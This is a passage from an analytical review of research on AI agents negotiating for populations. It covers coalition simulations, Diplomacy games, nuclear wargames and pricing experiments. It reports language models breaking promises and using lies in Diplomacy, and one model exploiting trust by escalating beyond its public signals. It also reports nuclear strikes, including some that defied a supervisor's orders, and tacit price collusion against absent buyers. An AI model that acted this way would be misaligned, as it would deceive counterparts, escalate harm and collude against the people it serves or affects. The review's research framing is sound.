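Making the company greedy reduced the rate of agreement for all three models, probably because the company had a veto and wrote the final offer. Making the environmental group greedy had mixed effects. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may have made concessions earlier when they faced one stubborn member. But each figure comes from about 20 games, so the rise from 55% to 80% is a difference of about five games.

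With GPT-4, saboteurs that chose their own target often failed to win support, because the other agents kept to proposals that most parties liked. Attacks on a named target worked better, especially when the saboteur's preferences were close to those of the company and the ministry. Those three could then form a powerful coalition, and the target got a lower score in the final deal.

Many of the deals counted as successes left one party with less than its minimum. With everyone compromising, GPT-4 satisfied at least five parties in 81% of games but all six in only 33%, so one party fell short in nearly half the games. Qwen2.5-72B never satisfied all six in this version, so one party fell short in every successful deal it made. If the parties were provinces, each of these deals would have left one population worse off than no deal, even though nobody had told the agents to exclude anyone.

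Two more recent reasoning models, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, did better, satisfying at least five parties in 90–95% of games and all six in 55–65%. A simple program with no language model satisfied all six parties in 47% of cases, more than GPT-4 did. It started with a random deal and let each party in turn change one issue at a time until the deal met that party's minimum. Provinces might therefore get fairer deals by using models to work out what each side needs and a fixed procedure to search for a deal.

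Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found that a model's ranking depends heavily on the game. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of games in the original scenario but in none in another scenario, where Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 80%. A government therefore shouldn't choose its delegate based on a ranking from a single game.

### Simulating the Flemish coalition talks

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulates the negotiations between the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld, which formed a coalition government after the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Its agents are closer to delegates of populations than agents with invented scores are, because their goals come from manifestos that real voters chose between.

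Ordinary language models tend to be too neutral and agreeable to act as partisans, so the researchers built each party's agent in three steps:

1. They divided the party's manifesto into passages and had a model write questions that a citizen might ask about each policy. Each question came with an answer in the party's voice and a rival answer that was either noncommittal or argued from an opposing ideology.
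2. They trained Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, to imitate the party's answers, and then to prefer them to the rival answers.
3. During the negotiations, the agent looked up as many as five relevant passages of its manifesto before each turn.

A further agent played the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks in Belgium. It ran on the model trained for N-VA, the largest party, but had instructions to act as a neutral broker and received a measure of each party's voting power. Over four rounds, it drafted and revised an agreement on each of 22 policy areas. In early tests, a formateur without party training favoured moderate parties even when it had the voting-power measure.

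Van Mulders and colleagues then used another model to trace each clause of the final agreement back through the parties' opening positions to their manifestos, and to check whether the clause appeared in the real 2019 agreement. The table combines three runs:

| Origin of the clause | Share of clauses | In the real agreement | Partly in it | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manifesto, intact | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
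| A manifesto, weakened | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Several manifestos combined | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| An opening position but no manifesto | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| Invented during the talks | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |
| All clauses | 100% | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% |

The simulation was better at finding the parties' common themes than at settling terms. Most of the partial matches had the right commitment but added an invented budget, deadline or institution. In education, 23% of clauses matched fully, but in finance only 1% did. Some clauses contradicted the real agreement, such as one that made a means test for social housing voluntary when the parties had made it compulsory. Errors in the terms would be a serious weakness in a treaty between provinces, where amounts and dates are often the main thing in dispute.

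To measure influence, the researchers gave a party three points for each clause that survived intact, two for a weakened clause and one for a share in a combined clause. N-VA had 40% of the influence with 50% of the coalition's seats, CD&V had 32% with 27%, and Open Vld had 28% with 23%. Seats may be the wrong comparison, because the coalition needed all three parties equally. It held 70 of the parliament's 124 seats, and a majority takes 63, so it would have lost its majority if any party had left. This could explain why influence was more even than seats. N-VA's lead may also be partly due to the formateur, which ran on N-VA's model in all three runs.

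The real agreement may have been in Gemma 3's training data, since the model came out years later, and this would inflate the matches. Human experts also haven't checked the tracing model's labels. Because the researchers chose the three parties in advance, the simulation only shows what a given coalition might agree on, not which coalition would form.

### Choosing partners

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, study which groups agents form when they can choose. They treat this as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own group. They distinguish three kinds of stability:

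- **Nash stability:** no agent would rather move by itself to another group or work alone.
- **Individual stability:** no agent can gain by moving to another group without making a member of that group worse off.
- **Core stability:** no set of agents could leave together and all do better.

In the experiment, six agents running on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 formed teams to answer questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. A team's value rose with its members' combined skills and fell with its size, since larger teams are harder to coordinate. Members split that value equally. Agents could switch teams one at a time until no agent chose to move or 30 rounds had passed.

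Guo and colleagues found that more trials ended in a Nash-stable arrangement when they used more detailed prompts to ask agents for their preferences. The share was 41.8% when they simply asked, 58.4% when they told agents to reason step by step, and 73.2% when they led agents through each team's skills, gaps and coordination costs. Random teams were stable 28.3% of the time. The more detailed prompts also made agents more likely to give the same answer when asked the same question again. In one trial with the simple prompt, an agent with inconsistent preferences kept joining and leaving the same team.

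Consistency would matter for provinces too, since it is hard to plan around an ally that keeps changing its mind. But the stability rates probably don't apply to provinces, because the experiment left out much of what makes alliances between governments unstable. Members received equal shares, so they never had to bargain over the gains, and such bargaining caused the cycle in the grant example. Guo and colleagues also assumed that agents report their preferences honestly and belong to one group at a time, but a province might share a flood agreement with one neighbour and a power grid with another. It would also care about coalitions it doesn't belong to, since two neighbours could agree to send their floodwater towards it.

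A mediator can help a coalition grow by suggesting a text that more parties would accept. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) simulates this with agents that each have an ideal sentence about how to tackle global warming. An AI mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a sentence that combines their positions, giving more weight to the larger one. In the basic version, an agent accepts if the new sentence is closer in meaning to its ideal than the status quo is. The process ends when one coalition contains a majority of the agents.

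A majority formed after about five proposals when the mediator generated ten candidate sentences and chose the one closest to the weighted average. It took 7.5 proposals with a single candidate and about 42 with random sentences. Some simulations required enough of a coalition's members to approve before any of them could leave. This rule produced compromises closer to the members' ideals, but when agents followed their preferences strictly, some runs hadn't reached a majority after 10,000 proposals.

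Agents in this model compare each proposal with a fixed status quo, not with the best offer another coalition might make. That makes a majority easier to reach, but the majority may not last, because some members might prefer a different deal with the outsiders. Briman and colleagues also assume that the mediator knows every agent's ideal sentence. A province that expected the mediator to aim for the average would have a reason to exaggerate its position.

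### Alliances and broken promises in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy has become a common test of how AI agents handle alliances. Seven players, each representing a European power, compete for a majority of the map's 34 supply centres. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Their promises are not binding, but a player usually needs help from others to advance.

In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program and played Diplomacy at a human level. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes Diplodocus, Meta's agent for a version of the game without messages, in which players have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. A 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy, not better communication, so its results don't show that it was an especially good negotiator.

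General-purpose language models can now play the full game without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had a range of models play France, usually against six copies of a smaller model. Larger models generally did better. For four of the models, the researchers used GPT-4o to identify promises in the messages and check whether the next moves kept them. Overall, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The rates varied widely by type of promise:

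| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To attack together | To support another's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

The models mostly kept promises to leave others alone and broke promises to help them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would most limit their freedom. Incompetence may also explain some of the broken promises, because the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The game rejected 6–14% of orders as invalid, depending on the model, and orders to support another unit were especially error-prone. An ally who needed the help might not easily tell a mistake from a deliberate betrayal, as with the involuntary defection that Putnam describes in treaty politics.

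The rates come from eight games per model, and GPT-4o's judgements were only moderately consistent when repeated. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Diplomacy rewards betrayal more than most treaties do, because only one player can win and the game then ends.

As most models gained territory, they rated their relations with the other powers as worse and worse. OpenAI's o3 was unusual in staying on good terms with other players while building a large army. These good relations may have held it back. It clearly outscored Kimi-K2 when the researchers removed all messages, but when the models could talk, its lead was small and may have been due to chance.

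Instructions also had a large effect. Models often kept their units in place, which wastes a turn, so Duffy and colleagues wrote increasingly aggressive prompts. With the most aggressive one, a small model won 9 of 10 games as France instead of 3. The same instruction could do a lot of harm if given to a real delegate. In another test, different models played Turkey and tried to win over the other powers, all of which considered Turkey an enemy. Apologies and lies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, although a single small model, Mistral-Small, played all the powers that Turkey had to persuade.

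Human players who talk more seem to win more often. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from online games, such as discussing specific moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight more often tended to gain more supply centres that year, and eventual winners used more tactics than losers at every stage. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation with gains, a modest 0.24. Talking may not have caused the success, since players with good prospects probably attract more partners. But winners still used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres.

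### Simulated treaty talks

Some simulations use real international institutions. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) has models predict how each of the 15 members of the United Nations Security Council will vote on a draft resolution, and whether it will pass. A resolution needs nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member, so a model has to consider both how many members support it and which ones. Predicting votes helps a delegate decide which drafts are worth proposing, but the text in this test is already final, so the models don't bargain over it.

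PoliCon, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, has models draft consensus texts based on 2,225 records from the European Parliament. Van Mulders and colleagues report that, on this benchmark, models without special steering systematically favoured the dominant party's position. If three provinces used such a model as a neutral drafter, its draft could put the smallest province at a disadvantage before the delegates began discussing it.

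Drawing on interviews with humanitarian negotiators and research on climate summits, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* that parties build agreements through many deals between pairs and small groups. They turned position papers from a climate negotiation exercise into games that work this way. At each turn, one party chooses a partner and proposes commitments for both of them. Once the partner accepts, neither can withdraw its commitments. The parties receive their payoffs only at the end of the game.

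The main difficulty is judging what a half-finished agreement is worth. Suppose a flood barrier has three sections, one in each province, and protects nobody until all three are complete. A delegate that considers only the immediate payoff will refuse to build the first section, because its province would pay for something that doesn't yet work. Benac and colleagues compared this short-sighted rule with an optimistic rule and a pessimistic one. Under the optimistic rule, a delegate assumes that the goals its party wants will be met anyway, so it focuses on the harm a new commitment might do. Under the pessimistic rule, it assumes that others may bring about outcomes its party dislikes, so it is more willing to accept early losses to secure some progress.

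No rule worked best in every game. The results depended on features such as how far the parties' interests conflicted and how many goals were all-or-nothing. A government would therefore need to know what kind of negotiation it was entering before choosing how its delegate should value partial deals.

The players in these games were planning and learning programs, not language models, and they knew one another's preferences exactly. Benac and colleagues scored each method by the parties' total gain compared with not negotiating. A method could therefore score well while leaving one country worse off, as Qwen2.5-72B did in the six-party game.

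## Simulated crises between AI-led states

Some researchers have put language models in charge of simulated states that can attack one another, whereas in most negotiation experiments the worst outcome is that the delegates fail to agree.

### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents each lead a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. A short description set out each nation's history and goals, which sometimes conflicted. Each day, the agents could send messages and choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, in three scenarios, one of which began without conflict.

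All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. They built up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. The figure was 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues present the study as an illustration of the risk, because the wording of the prompts probably affected the results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models in 2025, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

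In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, advise the American president during a fictional clash with China near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams facing the same crisis. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched them on 8. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first of the game's two moves, but the second showed no clear pattern.

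Lamparth and colleagues also varied the simulated players' backgrounds, but even describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the teams did. A delegate that was this insensitive to descriptions of the people it represented would behave the same way for a peaceful province as for a warlike one.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer and more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers: Alpha, with the better nuclear arsenal, and Beta, with the larger army. The seven scenarios included a race for mineral deposits and a dispute that tested one side's alliances.

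Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which didn't have to match.

Both sides' actions then took effect at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions, each with a score they couldn't see. Complete surrender scored −95, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions scored 0, a limited nuclear strike scored 450, and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. The side that took the higher-scoring action generally gained territory.

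Payne also included random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | 450 or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
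|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of games, at least one side reached 450, the level Payne counts as battlefield use of nuclear weapons. The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because two of the actions above 450 are threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

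GPT-5.2's 14% figure represents two all-out wars, neither of which it chose. In one game it chose a final nuclear warning, and in the other a series of smaller strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned both into all-out war. Gemini's only all-out war was deliberate and came on the fourth turn of a game whose prompt warned of an imminent enemy attack.

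*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Payne for including these accidents in the models' totals. Payne repeatedly explains how the two wars came about, but the criticism of the totals is fair. The accident rule was also limited to making actions more severe, whereas real accidents include orders that never arrive and weapons that fail.

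Eighteen of the games had accidents, 46 in total. Payne had prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about the accidents, but none did, and the opponents took them for deliberate aggression. A delegate that mistook a neighbouring province's broken sluice gate for deliberate aggression could start a conflict that neither province wanted.

### Deadlines, signals and concessions

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the models knew about it. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under the two conditions:

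| GPT-5.2's results | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often recognised that it was losing but still held back. In one race for minerals, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

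Payne suggests that training GPT-5.2 to avoid harm raised its threshold for escalating but didn't rule escalation out, though he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes, such as the threat of a coup or of a nuclear attack within hours. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. Still, a province that tested its delegate only in unhurried talks might learn little about how the delegate would act a week before the floods.

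The next table shows how often each model's action came within 50 points of its public signal:

| Model | Matched its signal | Went further | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but once it moved well into the nuclear range, its actions went further than its signals 60–70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Accidents may explain part of the pattern, since they happened only at nuclear levels and always made actions more severe. For one of GPT-5.2's accidental wars, Payne records a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000.

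The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them, so its opponents learned to discount them. The effect of the threats is hard to judge without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model chose one in any game. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

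### What the rules rewarded

The rules of the game may also explain this. A game could end in four ways: one side gained a decisive lead in territory, one side surrendered, both chose all-out war on the same turn, or time ran out. The two sides couldn't sign a settlement. One of the eight conceding actions included proposing a ceasefire, but the opponent couldn't formally accept it and would gain territory if it kept fighting.

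The scoring also removed much of the reason to settle. Nuclear strikes weakened both armies, but the side with more territory won, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. A mandate that ignored the harm from fighting would have a similar effect in the reservoir dispute. Fearon's question of why states fight when a deal would leave both better off therefore hardly applies to the simulation.

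One rule directly rewarded nuclear use by making threats against cities gain much less territory if neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. The simulation did not reward peace. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, but the side slightly ahead at the end still counted as the winner.

The rules don't fully explain the models' choices. Payne notes that the code didn't set an explicit overall goal, so the models could have valued lives above territory. When it had no deadline, GPT-5.2 often put avoiding nuclear war ahead of winning, which shows that the rules allowed restraint.

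### Playing a part

The prompts gave the models characters to play. Alpha's president was cautious, intellectual and concerned about his image, while Beta's premier was unpredictable, cunning, dramatic and highly tolerant of risk. Gemini was probably drawing on the premier's biography when it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. Some scenarios also pushed the models towards force. The one about a feared first strike included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action", and the one about a threatened coup included "all options must be considered".

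Payne answers that models need some context to reason about a crisis, and that Cold War material is a sensible choice because so much writing on strategy is about that period. Each model also played both leaders and kept its distinctive style in both roles. Payne argues that if the historical cues had determined the outcome, the models would have converged on the careful crisis management of the Cold War.

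This is a good argument that the script doesn't explain the differences between the models, but it leaves open how much the script made all three more aggressive. Researchers could measure that by repeating the games without the biographies or the warnings about weakness.

The number of games is also small. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline against other models, and most pairs of models met only once in a given scenario. Payne accepts that 21 games are enough to reveal major patterns but not to establish all of them with statistical confidence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the study thoughtful and more carefully qualified than most headlines about it. It criticises the sweeping conclusion that AI in military systems would necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which also has models play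 games from international relations, says its main aim isn't to show that models behave like human leaders or states.

### A benchmark of single decisions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models on many separate decisions instead of a long game. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The other 75 are split equally among arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond to another country's nuclear programme. The models acted as advisers because seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In each scenario, the models recommended one of several fixed options.

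Putting different countries in the same situations and adding sentences that raised the pressure produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each one five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in total. The table gives their results on escalation and arms control:

| Model | Chose no escalation | Threatened nuclear force | Used nuclear force | Declined arms-control cooperation |
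|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 53% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 69% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 52% |

The arms-control scenarios are the closest to treaty-making. In one, a nuclear power must decide whether to join a ban on nuclear tests. Restraint in a crisis didn't predict willingness to cooperate. Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model, but refused to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time. A government that picked its delegate for restraint in a crisis might therefore get one that turns down treaties.

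Some of these refusals probably occurred because the models could only cooperate or decline. Jensen and colleagues repeated a few prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Such conditional commitments are much closer to how treaties work than a simple yes or no.

Every arms-control prompt also included a sentence reporting a domestic opinion or concern. In the test-ban example, the concern was that joining might give rivals an advantage. Since no prompt left this sentence out, the benchmark can't show how much it affected the answers.

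The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A province could therefore get a dangerous recommendation from a delegate that had passed the same test the day before.

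The models' advice also varied with the country named. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and just under 10% for the United States. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier results in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States, so the pattern may depend on the task. Jensen and colleagues warn against treating every difference as bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Some answers for China, for instance, referred to its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But the differences suggest that a delegate's behaviour could depend on what its model has learned about a government, even if that government's people want something else.

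### Do the two studies agree?

Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models. Jensen and colleagues, however, find that models almost always avoid using nuclear weapons, and the researchers consider this consistent with the taboo. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached Payne's threshold for nuclear use in 9 of 14 games, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers on Jensen and colleagues' benchmark.

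Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Payne counts games, and an average game had about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of games that long would include it at least once. Payne's results are also less dramatic when counted by decision. He lists 28 actions at 450 or higher before the final turn of a game. Even if every final action was also that severe, such actions would make up about 11% of decisions, including some threats.

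The difference in counting can't explain GPT-5.2's results, however, because the model's rate on the benchmark is far too low to produce nuclear use in most games. More likely causes are the long exchanges with an opponent, the deadlines and the contest for territory. On the benchmark, adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike had a much smaller effect, raising GPT-5.2's combined rate of nuclear threats and use from 13% to 17%.

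The studies agree more closely on threats. All eight models in the benchmark were much more willing to recommend a nuclear threat than a nuclear strike, and Payne's models almost always made nuclear threats or sent similar signals. Similarly, delegates for two provinces might often threaten to cut off the water but rarely do it. DiGiovanni's model and the accidents in Payne's simulations both suggest that frequent threats can be dangerous even if neither side wants to carry them out.

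Developers have since released successors to the models in both studies, so neither study establishes how today's models would behave. Jensen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the successor to Claude Sonnet 4, which Payne tested, and it never chose to use nuclear weapons. But the task changed along with the model, so this isn't evidence that newer versions are safer. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that tests may not show what a government mainly needs to know, which is how its delegate would act outside a test.

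Another gap is that both studies used only English prompts. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. Two jurisdictions could therefore run the same model with equivalent mandates and get delegates that differ in how readily they use force, if those delegates reason in different languages.

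### A crisis with real mandates

None of these models acted on the preferences of a population. Rivera's agents had short national profiles, Payne's leaders had biographies, and the benchmark's models advised a named country. A mandate drawn from residents would include information these models lacked, such as what people would give up to avoid a fight, which losses they would never accept, and who would suffer most if talks failed.

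An experiment could start with two towns that share a reservoir. Researchers would ask residents how they value different amounts of water, and how much damage they would risk to get more. Delegates would then face the same simulated crisis under several conditions:

- **Biography:** the delegate plays a leader with an assigned personality, as in Payne's games.
- **Full mandate:** the delegate works from the residents' answers, including how they feel about the harm from fighting.
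- **Partial mandate:** the delegate knows how residents value the water but not the harm.
- **Swapped mandates:** each delegate keeps its town's name but receives the other town's preferences.

The delegates would need a settlement that both could sign, and the researchers would score each outcome by the residents' own valuations, so a fight would destroy something that counts toward the score. Some games should have a deadline, to test whether a delegate that follows its mandate early on still does so on the last turn. Human negotiators with the same mandates would provide a comparison that both Payne's study and the benchmark lack.

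If delegates fought less with the full mandate than with the partial one, governments could reduce the risk by making sure mandates account for the harm from fighting. If all four conditions produced the same behaviour, as with Lamparth's pacifists and sociopaths, the model's own tendencies would determine whether delegates fought, and better surveys of residents wouldn't fix that. The swapped mandates would help separate the mandate's influence from the model's, because a delegate that represents people should change its behaviour when their preferences change, even if the town's name stays the same.

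## Collusion between AI agents, and deals made at others' expense

Delegates that cooperate can still do harm if they do so at someone else's expense. The eastern and western delegates could serve their own residents well by agreeing on a flood barrier that sends the water into a southern province with no delegate at the talks. They could also sign a treaty that suits the AI systems themselves but leaves both provinces worse off. Researchers have run many experiments on the first kind of collusion, mostly in simulated markets, where the absent party is the buyer. The second kind appears mainly in hypothetical scenarios.

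### High prices without an agreement

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers each make a product at a cost of 1 per unit. If each seller charges the best price for itself given what the others charge, all four charge 1.33, the competitive price, and each earns 0.08 per round. A single owner of all four would charge 2.05, the monopoly price, and each seller would earn 0.20. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and its rivals earn 0.08 each.

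High prices therefore last only if something discourages the cut. Suppose the other sellers would respond by charging the competitive price forever. The seller that cuts gets 0.34 once and 0.08 in every later round, instead of 0.20 in every round. If its discount factor is d, it does better to keep its price high when

0.20/(1 − d) > 0.34 + 0.08d/(1 − d),

which means when d is above about 0.54. Sellers who are patient enough can thus keep prices high without ever discussing it, as long as each expects the others to retaliate. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is hard to prosecute, because competition law generally requires an agreement.

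Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn to do this by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. Here, the situation is what the sellers charged recently, and the action is a new price. After each round, the program updates the estimate for the price it just charged:

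new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one round's result moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.

The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' study couldn't communicate, knew nothing about the market beforehand and had no instructions to collude. They typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one of two programs to cut its price for one round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The researchers interpret this as punishment followed by renewed cooperation. Programs also colluded in markets with three or four sellers, but less. The main caveat is that the programs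 learned slowly, typically needing hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish.

### Are the programs really punishing each other?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the two-seller experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices again ended up high, about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. After one program's price was forced down, its rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006.

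The researchers then stopped the programs from learning and examined the strategies they had learned. Forcing one program to raise its price, which a colluding rival should welcome, also made the rival's price fall in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices settled at the same levels wherever they started, so their return after a cut is no evidence of a deliberate scheme. The supposed punishment also failed to make cheating unprofitable. A one-round cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best response to the partner's fixed strategy, which the programs had not found, would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average.

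*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between genuine collusion, which rewards and punishments sustain, and spurious collusion, in which programs fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Identical programs may be especially prone to the spurious kind. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) cites earlier work on two identical programs with no randomness. These programs always change their prices together, so neither learns what happens when it charges less than the other.

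Buyers pay the same high price in both cases, but the remedy may differ. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained with different partners, the price increase shrank by 80%. Calvano and colleagues had also swapped partners but let the programs keep learning, and profits fell from 85% of the possible gain from collusion to about 20%, then partly recovered. If two delegates had drifted into a habit of overcharging the south, replacing one of them might therefore help for a while.

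These results may have little bearing on the software that firms use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in pricing.

### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the competitor.

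The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to those of a monopoly. Asking agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones made almost no difference, although theory predicts that less patient sellers collude less.

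Agents with the first version also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more.

Newer models still show this tendency. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

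A government could therefore overcharge a neighbour without intending to. If the eastern and western provinces both sell water to the south, each might tell its delegate only to maximise long-run revenue. Neither mandate would look suspicious to an auditor, and asking the delegate might not help. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no.

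Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of two products to make and came to specialise in different ones without being told to. Two provinces could similarly avoid selling to each other's customers, leaving each buyer with only one supplier.

Collusion becomes weaker when the sellers' circumstances differ, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Most of their agents ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1:

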